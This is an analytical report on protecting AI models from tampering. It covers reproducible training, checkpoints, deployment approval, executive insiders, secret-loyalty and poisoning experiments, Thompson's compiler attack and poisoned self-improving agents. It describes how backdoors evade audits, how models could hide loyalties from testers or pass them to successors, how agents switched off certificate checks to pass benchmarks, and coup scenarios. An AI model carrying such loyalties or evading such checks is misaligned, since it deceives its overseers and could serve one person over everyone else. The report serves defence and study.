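For ordinary software, one such method is a reproducible build, in which independent groups compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, passed these tests when run continuously. The method could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the stored source code was clean and a build on an uncompromised machine would have produced a different file from the one the company shipped. The equivalent for a model is to train it again from the same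 data.

### Re-running parts of training

The weights change at every training step, so an auditor cannot check them against a fixed reference hash. The auditor must instead start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps with the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne cite Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed this method for checking whether developers were following rules on large training runs.

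In practice, two untampered runs rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Thousands of chips training a model together may add up their results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over many steps.

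If an auditor accepts results that only approximately match, an attacker can hide changes within the permitted difference. Liu and Tsai measured how much could be hidden in the much simpler task of quantising a finished model. Randomly placed changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 2 billion in a model with a trillion, could pass as ordinary variation between computers. A carefully targeted change also escaped their statistical test. They therefore rely on exact reproduction, and found a compiler setting that achieved it on the machines they tested with almost no loss of quality.

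Reproducing training exactly is harder but possible on a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by computing at higher precision than they needed and recording how they rounded borderline values. Their largest model, GPT-2, had 117 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 8,000 times as large. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still described repeatable training as promising but in need of more research.

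Cost is the other obstacle. Repeating the whole run would double the computing bill, so auditors would have to repeat a sample. Suppose they divide the run into 1,000 equal segments and repeat 50 of them at random. This would cost about 5% as much as the original training, or nearly $4 million for a run like GPT-4's, which cost an estimated $78 million. The auditors would have about a 64% chance of choosing at least one altered segment if an attacker had tampered with 20, but only a 5% chance if the attacker had tampered with one.

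An attacker may need to tamper with only one segment of the training run. An insider could feed the model 250 poisoned documents within a few steps and leave them out of the records. Later training would have more chance to weaken the effect of documents added early, so auditors might check the last segments most heavily.

A matching result shows that the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights. The comparison would expose secretly used data or hand-edited weights, but not poisoned documents in the archive, because the second run would learn from them too. SolarWinds' customers could have relied on a rebuild only because the stored source code was clean, and a company can't assume that text from the public web is clean.

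### How many checkpoints to keep

Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights before and after each step of a run, along with the data, random seeds and other settings used, so that auditors can repeat any step. They expect the amount of storage needed to be a major obstacle.

For example, a model with a trillion weights, which fill 2 terabytes, might be trained in a million steps of five seconds each, or about 58 days. To resume training from a checkpoint, auditors also need the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that determines how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these averages add 8 terabytes.

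| Checkpoint saved | Number of checkpoints | Weights only | Weights and optimiser state | Time between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000,000 | 2 exabytes | 10 exabytes | 5 seconds |
| Every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 2 petabytes | 10 petabytes | 83 minutes |
| Every 10,000 steps | 100 | 200 terabytes | 1 petabyte | 14 hours |

An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand. If storage costs $20 per terabyte each month, keeping the weights from every step would cost $40 million a month. Within two months, the total cost would exceed the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The company would also have to write 400 gigabytes a second to storage throughout the run. Saving the weights every thousand steps would cost $40,000 a month, or $200,000 with the optimiser state, which a large company could easily afford.

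This saving leaves 83 minutes between checkpoints. If an intruder edits the weights just after one checkpoint, the next will contain the effect of the edit mixed with a thousand legitimate updates, and comparing the two files will not separate them. Auditors could still detect the edit by repeating the thousand steps, but only if the data records are complete and the arithmetic is repeatable. If the intruder trained the model on extra examples and kept no record of them, repeating the steps might show that something had happened but not what the examples were.

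Some records are small enough to keep for every step. A million 32-byte hashes take up 32 megabytes, and a million loss values, which would expose crude edits, take up less. If auditors can reproduce the run exactly, they can use the hashes to find the first step where the original run departed from the records.

Early checkpoints also help when somebody discovers a backdoor long after training. Auditors can test the middle checkpoint for it, then the middle of whichever half contains its first appearance, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, ten tests narrow the search to the gap between two consecutive checkpoints. In a run on 100 trillion tokens, that gap still covers 100 billion tokens of data. The search also identifies only when the model had learned the behaviour. If the attacker scattered the poisoned documents across the collection, many of them came before that gap.

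Even so, the company would know which checkpoints showed no sign of the backdoor and could restart from one of them, although some poisoned documents may already have affected it. Later auditors may also have better detection methods, and old checkpoints let them apply these to the model's whole history. A very capable model might conceal a loyalty from its testers, but an early version would presumably be less able to.

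These benefits hold only if the attacker can't alter the old files. The write-once storage that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for training data would also suit checkpoints. The company also has to guard each checkpoint against theft, since a late one is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

### Approving a deployment

A hash check only confirms that a model matches its reference, so whoever chooses the reference decides what customers get. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve every new deployment, and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the model-signing standard, notes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it. The deploying team therefore needs a reliable way to check that it has the right files.

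The Grok changes suggest that the approval should cover more than the weights. The same people could approve a single bundle containing the weights, any adapters, the complete system prompt and the classifiers that monitor conversations. Changing even one line of the prompt would then require new approval.

xAI already had a review process for prompts in May 2025, and somebody got round it. A rule that depends on employees' cooperation is weaker than one that the servers enforce. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a tool that adds a signature check before a model starts on a server. A company could require two signatures from different people in the same way. This would have stopped the February change, which one employee made alone, unless a colleague had agreed to sign it.

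Reviews also slow down urgent repairs. A company whose chatbot is praising Hitler does not want to wait for a second approver. It could let any engineer on duty switch the system off or return to an earlier approved bundle, while still requiring two people to introduce anything new. An attacker with one stolen account could then interrupt the service or bring back an old version, but could not install their own model. The company would have to withdraw approval from old bundles with known faults, since outdated instructions caused xAI's trouble in July.

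Banerjee and Aarne want the deployment log to record who approved the model, what tests it had passed and how the company intended it to behave. The record of intended behaviour would help investigators judge oddities such as Grok 4 consulting Musk's views, because they could see whether anyone had asked for it. The people who deploy models should not be able to edit the log.

The same controls should apply to models that only employees use. A company may treat such a model as an experiment and let one researcher start it without approval, even though the model might write code for the next model or filter its training data. An internal model may also lack the safeguards of the public version, and it has no outside users to notice changes. People outside xAI exposed both the February and the May changes to Grok.

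The approvers have to be independent of each other, because two signatures offer little protection if one approver can order the other to sign.

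## Insiders with authority over the model

A chief executive can give that kind of order to almost anyone in the company. Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as limited by their own access and expertise, and at risk of criminal prosecution if caught. That description fits a disgruntled engineer better than an executive, who can demand more access and use other people's expertise.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. It focuses on leaders of AI companies and governments.

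### How a leader could seize power

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse or talk to a journalist. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check.

Suppose an AI company's models become better at AI research than its staff. The chief executive replaces most of the researchers with copies of a model that follows his instructions, then tells those copies to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model does the same to its successor. Eventually the armed forces buy drones and command systems built with the company's models, which obey him when he chooses to act. He would not need to control the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

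The more people a secret project needs, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If a project needs 20 engineers and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI does the work of 18 of them, only two engineers remain and the chance that neither reports it is 81%.

A leader could also restrict access to the model without altering it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few officials have sole access to the best hacking capabilities and use them to take over the army's robots. A check for tampering would find nothing, because the model is intact.

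Every step depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking, strategy or weapons design. In April 2025, Forethought judged that the deception researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed. The last step also requires armed forces to use autonomous weapons widely and to miss the loyalty in their tests. Forethought argues that these tests may come too late, because secretly loyal models inside the company could by then have put great effort into passing them.

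It takes fewer assumptions to imagine a model loyal to an executive being used inside the company than being bought by an army, since an executive already has a large say in what the staff work on and which model they use. Such a model would be a serious problem even if no army bought it, because it could give the board or a regulator misleading advice.

### Controls that also bind executives

Under RAND's framework, a senior executive must be among those who approve a new full copy of the weights, but Forethought wants security that would hold against that executive. Different teams of people would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review all the code. Staff would hash the weights immediately after training and store the hash in several safe places, so that nobody could alter both the weights and the only record of them.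 A test team would try, in realistic conditions, to insert a secret loyalty and to gain access to models without safeguards.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise recommends "zero-trust" control of the training process, including for executives. In a zero-trust system, the software checks every request, regardless of the requester's rank or location.

These controls constrain an executive only if somebody can refuse the executive. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but still expects them to reduce the risk. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract with a government, are outside the leader's control. Many people might also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, which the controls would prevent.

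Removing a control may also alert people who would otherwise have noticed nothing. It is less likely to do so if the control was a nuisance, because the executive then has a respectable reason to drop it. Forethought notes that many of its measures could slow the company down or create legal risk, so making them easy to follow helps keep them in place.

### When a secret change is authorised

Banerjee describes preserving integrity as making sure that nobody can make "unauthorized or secret" edits. The definition includes secret edits because a chief executive may have the power to approve changes to the company's models, so a secret change by the executive might not be unauthorised. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal either. An employee changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone, but the change was visible to anyone who requested the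 prompt. A chief executive's hidden instruction would have the executive's approval but be concealed from everybody else.

The word "secret" needs a limit too, because companies have good reasons to hide some things from the public, such as how their data filters work. Under the research agenda's definition, secrecy depends on whether operators, auditors, users and other affected parties know of the loyalty. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an October 2025 essay, Banerjee instead requires that the model advance an actor's interests and that the loyalty be difficult to uncover. It can be difficult to uncover because tests and examination of the model's internal activity fail, or because the institution's rules keep reasonable evaluators from the information they need.

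Under this definition, a crude loyalty that any competent auditor could find in an afternoon is secret if the company doesn't allow audits. The same model would stop being secretly loyal once the company allowed them, even if its weights had not changed. It is odd for a description of a model to depend on whether auditors have access, but the definition suits the case of an executive, whose power to refuse an inspection is part of the danger.

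A company could avoid some of this difficulty by giving authority to a procedure instead of a person, as Clark and Wilson did for bookkeeping. A change would count as authorised only if the required people had approved it knowing what it did. The company would have to adopt this rule before anyone wanted to break it. An executive who acted alone or lied to the approvers would then lack authority, regardless of title.

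### Published rules and outside checks

Some companies publish documents on how their models should behave. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two. Anthropic's constitution says the company does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by leaving out certain viewpoints.

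An executive who ordered a secret loyalty at either company would be contradicting its public statement, and employees asked to help would know that. But nobody can tell from the statement alone whether the model follows it. Finke and Casper found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than controversies about others. This could be unintentional, so it does not establish a secret loyalty. A tester looking for one would still make the same kind of comparison, between how the model treats the suspected principal and how it treats similar people or companies.

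Forethought wants these documents to say that models must obey the law and must refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. For military use and AI research, several outside parties would see the full text, and the public would see a redacted version. The rule against inserting loyalties is hard to apply because researchers studying how to detect them must first create some. Forethought suggests that models could help with such work if several named people approve it, or that staff could review the logs afterwards and check them against each person's duties.

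Somebody also has to interpret the document when it is unclear. Forethought warns that if models follow whatever the document's writers meant, the writers gain far too much power, because they could have intentions that no other reader would detect in the text.

Outside auditors could check whether a model has a hidden objective. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal activity, its training data, and the training code and its change history. If a company refuses, its own staff could audit with full access while outsiders audit with less. An executive could still try to choose a friendly auditor, or present a clean model while the company used another. The auditors may also have much weaker AI than the company. Forethought therefore wants companies to share their most advanced AI research capabilities with auditors and employees, and governments to buy military AI from several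 developers.

Government oversight is little help if the head of government is the person seeking power. Forethought therefore proposes informing legislators from all the major parties as well as officials.

### A model loyal to one politician

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper on the programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, cites evidence that researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that black-box audits miss. It also cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering political questions.

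Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the user's views did not fit this description or the politician was different, and the model refused. In new conversations that met the conditions, models of all three sizes showed loyalty to the politician about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most one of 100 conversations about another politician.

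The auditors knew more in some audits than in others. Their methods included asking the model direct questions, writing the beginning of an answer for it to continue, and letting it write both sides of a conversation.

| What the auditors knew | How often these methods exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | Never |
| That models can have secret loyalties | Never |
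| The above, and the condition that activates this one | Never |
| That models can have secret loyalties, and which politician this one serves | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

The research agenda's claim that direct questioning never worked is therefore true only of auditors who did not know who the politician was. When auditors did know, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% of answers from the smallest and largest models and 17% from the mid-sized one.

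Each zero comes from a small test. The five methods produced a total of 150 answers for each model and level of knowledge. Even if all the answers were independent, finding nothing would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. A company could ask 100,000 questions, and at a rate of 0.1%, about 100 answers would reveal the loyalty, though somebody would still have to recognise them.

Even auditors who knew both the politician and the condition had difficulty recognising the trained models. They used Petri, the tool that has one model question another, and found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with these models. But the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. Comparing politicians worked better. When Lamerton and Roger applied their other methods to the middle-sized model, again knowing the politician and the condition, 18% of its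 answers favoured the politician it served, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four alternatives.

Checking the training data was more promising than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, only one of the three with the highest rating was, but they argue that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

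That is true if investigators can look into every alarm. The monitor also gave its highest rating to about 2% of the clean conversations in each mixture, so a clean set of 100,000 would produce about 2,000 false alarms. The poisoned conversations were blatant, since they encouraged political violence, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the monitor might miss subtler data. An executive who controls the archive could also withhold the poisoned conversations from the monitor.

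Even this narrow loyalty took far more data than a simple backdoor. A version of the middle-sized model trained only to praise the politician after a fixed phrase learned to do so every time from fewer than 900 examples. A broader loyalty might need even more data. Subtly favouring someone is very different from reasoning strategically about how to advance their interests, as a commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such strategic reasoning in a secretly loyal model of the kind Forethought describes.

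### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

Grok 4, a deployed model, tended to consult Elon Musk's views. xAI said this tendency arose by accident because the model could identify who had made it. Such a model might use Musk's opinions as a guide to what it should say.

No published investigation by outsiders with access to xAI's training records has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the case does not meet the definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which requires intent. The agenda uses the case to illustrate what undisclosed favour towards one person can look like, "whether deliberate or not", and the case is evidence only of that.

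The research on this threat also comes from a small group of collaborators. Joe Kwon published the research agenda with nine co-authors, including Davidson, Banerjee, Lamerton and Roger, so their work does not amount to several independent confirmations.

### What a dangerous loyalty would require

Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty could do catastrophic harm only if the attacker can reliably instil the intended loyalty and the model can conceal it. The model must also be capable enough to act on the loyalty and be used in places where it can do so.

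It is hard to tamper with a model reliably because training can change it more broadly than intended. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models became hostile in many other contexts, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. Someone who tried to make a model favour North Korea's leader on nuclear questions might get one that praised authoritarian rulers in general, which users would notice.

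Banerjee sees little evidence that attackers will be stopped by a backdoor or loyalty spreading beyond its intended target, and cites the Phantom Transfer experiment and Lamerton and Roger. Both support his claim less than he suggests. In Phantom Transfer, a backdoor meant to respond to Ronald Reagan also responded somewhat to the United States. When Lamerton and Roger left out the conversations in which the model refuses, the model also showed the loyalty in up to 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, especially similar ones. Putting the refusals back nearly eliminated this. Unintended spread therefore seems to make more work for the attacker without preventing the attack, at least for narrow loyalties in small models.

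Banerjee is least sure that attackers can meet the condition of concealment. A human spy can think in private, but a company can read much of a model's written reasoning and close any channel it does not monitor. He expects such monitoring to become harder as models improve. The research agenda adds that even good monitoring might still allow subtle, low-stakes favours.

Investigators who find that a model favours one person must also prove that someone intended it to, which is hard to do from outside the company, as Grok 4 illustrates.

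Banerjee worries most about AI becoming able to train its successors, because a loyal model could then pass on its loyalty without further help. In its research note on data poisoning, Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic when AI matches human experts at AI research.

The loyalty also has to survive the rest of the company's training. If an attacker inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. The attacker would have to make the model resist correction or insert the loyalty at the end of training. Companies continue to train their models after release, so an ordinary employee may not know when training will end, but an executive could influence the schedule.

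### Advantages for defenders

Banerjee nevertheless considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than harmful goals that emerge by accident in training. He gives five reasons, most of which weaken if the attacker runs the company.

Defenders could run the same procedure an attacker would use to create a loyalty in a model, study the traces it leaves, and look for those traces in other models. Banerjee calls this possible rather than likely. The approach assumes that the defenders are at least as clever as the attacker and have as much computing power. If the attacker is the chief executive of the leading AI company, outside auditors would probably have less of both.

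He also expects attackers to have an AI researcher do the technical work, so at some point a person must tell it what to do. Defenders could monitor what people write to models, which is easier to understand than the output of a very capable AI. This fails if the executive can switch off the logs or use an unlogged copy of the model. The attacker might also split the job into requests that each look like ordinary research. And once a model loyal to the attacker can alter its successors, the attacker doesn't need to send it any more instructions.

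A loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to exist in its competitors' models. A government that distrusts one model could give the same task to models from three companies and investigate when their answers differ. But models also disagree for innocent reasons, and a state might infiltrate more than one company. Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model to check its model against.

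Discovering a hidden loyalty in a model can also stop the attacker from trying again, because the company can dismiss the person responsible and the state can prosecute them. This does not apply to accidental misalignment, which has no culprit. It is also harder to exclude an attacker that is a state, as Banerjee concedes, and employees cannot dismiss their chief executive. Knowing whom the model favours does not prove who tampered with it, since an enemy could train a model to favour an executive and then arrange for someone to discover the loyalty.

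His last reason is that only a limited number of people could plausibly be principals. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states, and 500 to 2,000 if he includes every technical insider. Testers could check for loyalty to each person by name.

In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors who knew the principal still usually failed, which suggests that names alone are not enough. Auditors would also have to try possible activation conditions. With 25 principals, 100 conditions and 20 Petri conversations for each combination, this takes 50,000 conversations, which a large company could probably afford. With 2,000 principals, it takes 4 million.

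Twenty conversations may also be too few. In the models trained on diluted poison, auditors who knew both the politician and the condition saw the loyalty in three of 60 conversations. At that rate, 20 conversations would have only about a 64% chance of showing it at least once. Unaltered models also sometimes give similar answers, and a very capable model might recognise the test and behave well.

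### Misuse of an unaltered model

People can misuse a model without changing it or copying its weights. Employees at AI companies have access to helpful-only models, which follow harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. Companies need these models for some legitimate work, such as measuring what a model could do if misused. Forethought expects companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, but not necessarily for executives, who could demand unmonitored use to save time or reduce legal liability.

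Someone might instead use a password that removes an ordinary model's refusals. Banerjee does not count this as a secret loyalty, because the unlocked model obeys whoever is using it. If the company built the password for its testers, an outsider who learns it and uses it is using the model without authorisation but hasn't tampered with it. If an employee secretly trained the password into the model, it is a backdoor and the model has lost its integrity. If only that employee knows the password, the unlocked model serves one person in practice, even if it isn't disposed to favour them.

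The difference matters for detection because a usage log can record the password when someone types it, but a loyalty that works without a password leaves no such entry.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The company had limited access to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that there were a handful of these users.

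According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and did not use it for attacks. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

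According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went further. Anthropic therefore confirmed that it was investigating, but did not confirm every detail of the report. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it is harder to verify that the group did nothing harmful.

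Protecting the weights from theft would not have helped, because the group did not need to copy them. It could send prompts and read the answers, as a partner would. A limit on outbound data would not have stopped the group either, since the code for a simple website is tiny.

Tighter control of accounts might have helped. The contractor had permission to evaluate models for another company, and Anthropic could have tied that permission to one person and one device so that shared credentials would not work. Comparing the account's activity with the contractor's duties might also have raised suspicion, though building a simple website could pass for a test of the model's coding ability.

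### Approval and logs that nobody can erase

For helpful-only models, Forethought suggests an interface that records and monitors every use, or a rule requiring permission from several people. It also suggests that companies could avoid training such models, but that would make dangerous capabilities harder to measure and would not remove the risk. Anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to train its refusals away, and technical staff fine-tune models all the time. Forethought says this problem needs more research, and proposes requiring more signatures and closer review for projects that use a lot of computing power.

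A log restrains an executive only if the executive cannot edit it. A common method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to people who do not answer to the same boss, such as a board member and an outside auditor. A rewritten log would not match their copies.

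The chain cannot reveal use that never entered the log. An executive might have someone run a copy of the model on machines that record nothing. The company could look for this by comparing the log with the total use of its chips. If the chips ran for a combined million hours in a month and the log accounts for 970,000, the remaining 30,000 hours are equivalent to about 41 chips running all month. Reviewers would have to ask what the chips were doing in those hours and check whether the answer was true.

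Someone also has to read the records. Forethought warns that a single session may look like lawful lobbying or ordinary security work, and that a pattern may appear only across many sessions. It would like models to alert independent people when a user asks for help with a coup. A helpful-only model might follow an instruction to keep quiet, so a separate system would have to alert them.

An executive's conversations with a model will include information that most employees should not see, such as details of a legal dispute or a planned acquisition. The company could let only the board and an outside auditor read the records of those conversations, provided the executive cannot unilaterally dismiss the auditor or choose which conversations the auditor sees.

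## AI agents that can change code and training data

At Anthropic, AI agents now write most of the code and lead part of the research. An agent is a model that can run programs, edit files and work through a long task with little supervision. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned agents among the possible attackers of a model's integrity. An agent without bad goals could do the same damage if an outsider had poisoned it or taken over its account.

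### How much of the work agents do

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated. Its leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which also count scripts and experimental code.

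In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. This increase matters for integrity regardless of how much productivity rose, because somebody has to check all that code. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculates from it that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new lines are as good as the old ones and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with him.

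In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August, but none had reached AL5.

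Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore self-reported and relies on Claude models to assess Claude's own role. At AL4 a person still supplies the prompt, so the figure does not mean that Claude chose the goals of a quarter of the research.

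### What agents can reach

An AI agent needs permission to make changes itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest code for an engineer to paste. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two or three days. An agent with that much access could presumably also change the settings used to train a future model.

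AI agents can affect a successor model through its code, training data or evaluations. An agent that maintains the training code or a data filter could introduce a small fault among thousands of legitimate changes. An agent that writes training examples could pass on its own traits, possibly without visible signs in the text. An agent that writes tests or records scores could get a flawed successor approved. Rules about who may change sensitive code would help if they applied to agents as well as staff, but limits on outbound data would not prevent any of these problems.

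Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood. It raises this as one possibility in a future where AI systems develop their successors on their own, which it says they cannot yet do.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known since the 1970s that a tool that helps build its own successor can pass on a hidden change. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a binary that the machine runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version builds the next.

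Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

He then showed that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. Suppose programmers want the symbol "\v" to stand for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first have to write the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once they have built and installed that version, they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

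The attack combines the two ideas:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password known only to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles itself, it inserts both changes into the new binary. The self-copying program makes this possible.
3. The attacker builds this altered source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result.
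4. The attacker restores the clean source code.

Anyone who now rebuilds the compiler from clean source gets another altered compiler, and any login program it builds accepts the secret password. Reading the source of either program does not reveal the tampering. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code.

Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original program and ran it, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). It was only 99 lines long, with a 20-line script. The altered compiler was 12,918 bytes, compared with 10,724 for the clean one, and a rebuild from clean source produced the larger version again. In the 1970s, Thompson had let one other group of programmers obtain the altered compiler. They noticed something was wrong because a bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. Without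 that bug, they might have used it for much longer.

### How far the comparison holds for trained models

The comparison holds in that reviewers cannot judge a new model only from the files they can read. If an earlier model filtered the training data or graded the answers, its faults may have affected the new model even though the code and written rules look sound. Reviewers' trust in the new model therefore depends on whether they can trust the earlier one.

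But a compiler directly produces the next compiler and copies Thompson's change perfectly, whereas a model influences its successor only through the code, data and judgements it contributes. These contributions can leave records, and later training may weaken whatever the successor picks up. The attack is therefore less reliable than Thompson's, and defenders have more places to look for it.

A model is harder to defend against in other ways. Thompson's program searched for particular lines of source code, so a programmer who happened to rewrite those lines would have disabled it. A capable agent could recognise a training program however it was written. McDanel (2025) adds in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that an analyst can find malicious instructions in a compiler's binary by following its logic, but that nobody can reliably do this with a model's weights.

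The best-known defence against Thompson's attack also doesn't transfer well to AI models. Cox explains that programmers can compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler. The resulting compiler should behave identically to the suspect one, even though their binaries differ. If programmers use each of the two to compile the same source again, the outputs should match bit for bit, and a mismatch suggests hidden code. An AI company could have an unrelated model prepare a second training run, but the two trained models would differ for many innocent reasons, so a difference would be little evidence of tampering.

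### An experiment with agents that rewrite themselves

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested a version of Thompson's attack on three research systems whose agents improve themselves. Each agent consists of a model and its scaffolding, meaning the instructions, tools and other code around the model. The agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, studies its results and rewrites parts of the scaffolding to do better, then repeats this over several generations. The model's weights never change, so the experiment covers how instructions and tools pass from one generation to the next but does not directly test the training of a successor.

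The attackers could change only the benchmark. Its tasks required code that fetches a web page over an encrypted connection. Such code normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. Every server in the poisoned benchmark had a certificate that this check would reject, so an agent could pass only by switching the check off. Roesner and Kohno then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, where there was no reason to switch off the check. They also let some contaminated agents continue to evolve on other benchmarks to see whether the fault would disappear.

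| System and model | Unsafe answers after the poisoned benchmark | After further evolution on a clean benchmark | On a general security benchmark | On a benchmark designed to remove this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

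Agents that had evolved only on clean benchmarks gave no unsafe answers. The other agents kept a faulty instruction or tool because the later benchmarks gave them little reason to remove it, whereas the fault in Thompson's compiler persisted by copying itself. Only the benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison had much effect, and even then just one of the three systems, Hyperagents, deleted the instruction completely.

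The attack also failed in several settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine normally includes an instruction for its agent to avoid improvements that suit only one benchmark, and Roesner and Kohno had to change that instruction before the attack worked. The attack still failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the modified version, though it worked against that model in the other two systems. Attempts to plant a backdoor that returned sensitive data mostly failed. The benchmarks used in the successful attacks consisted entirely of tasks built around the flaw, and nobody knows whether a few such tasks hidden in a large benchmark would be enough.

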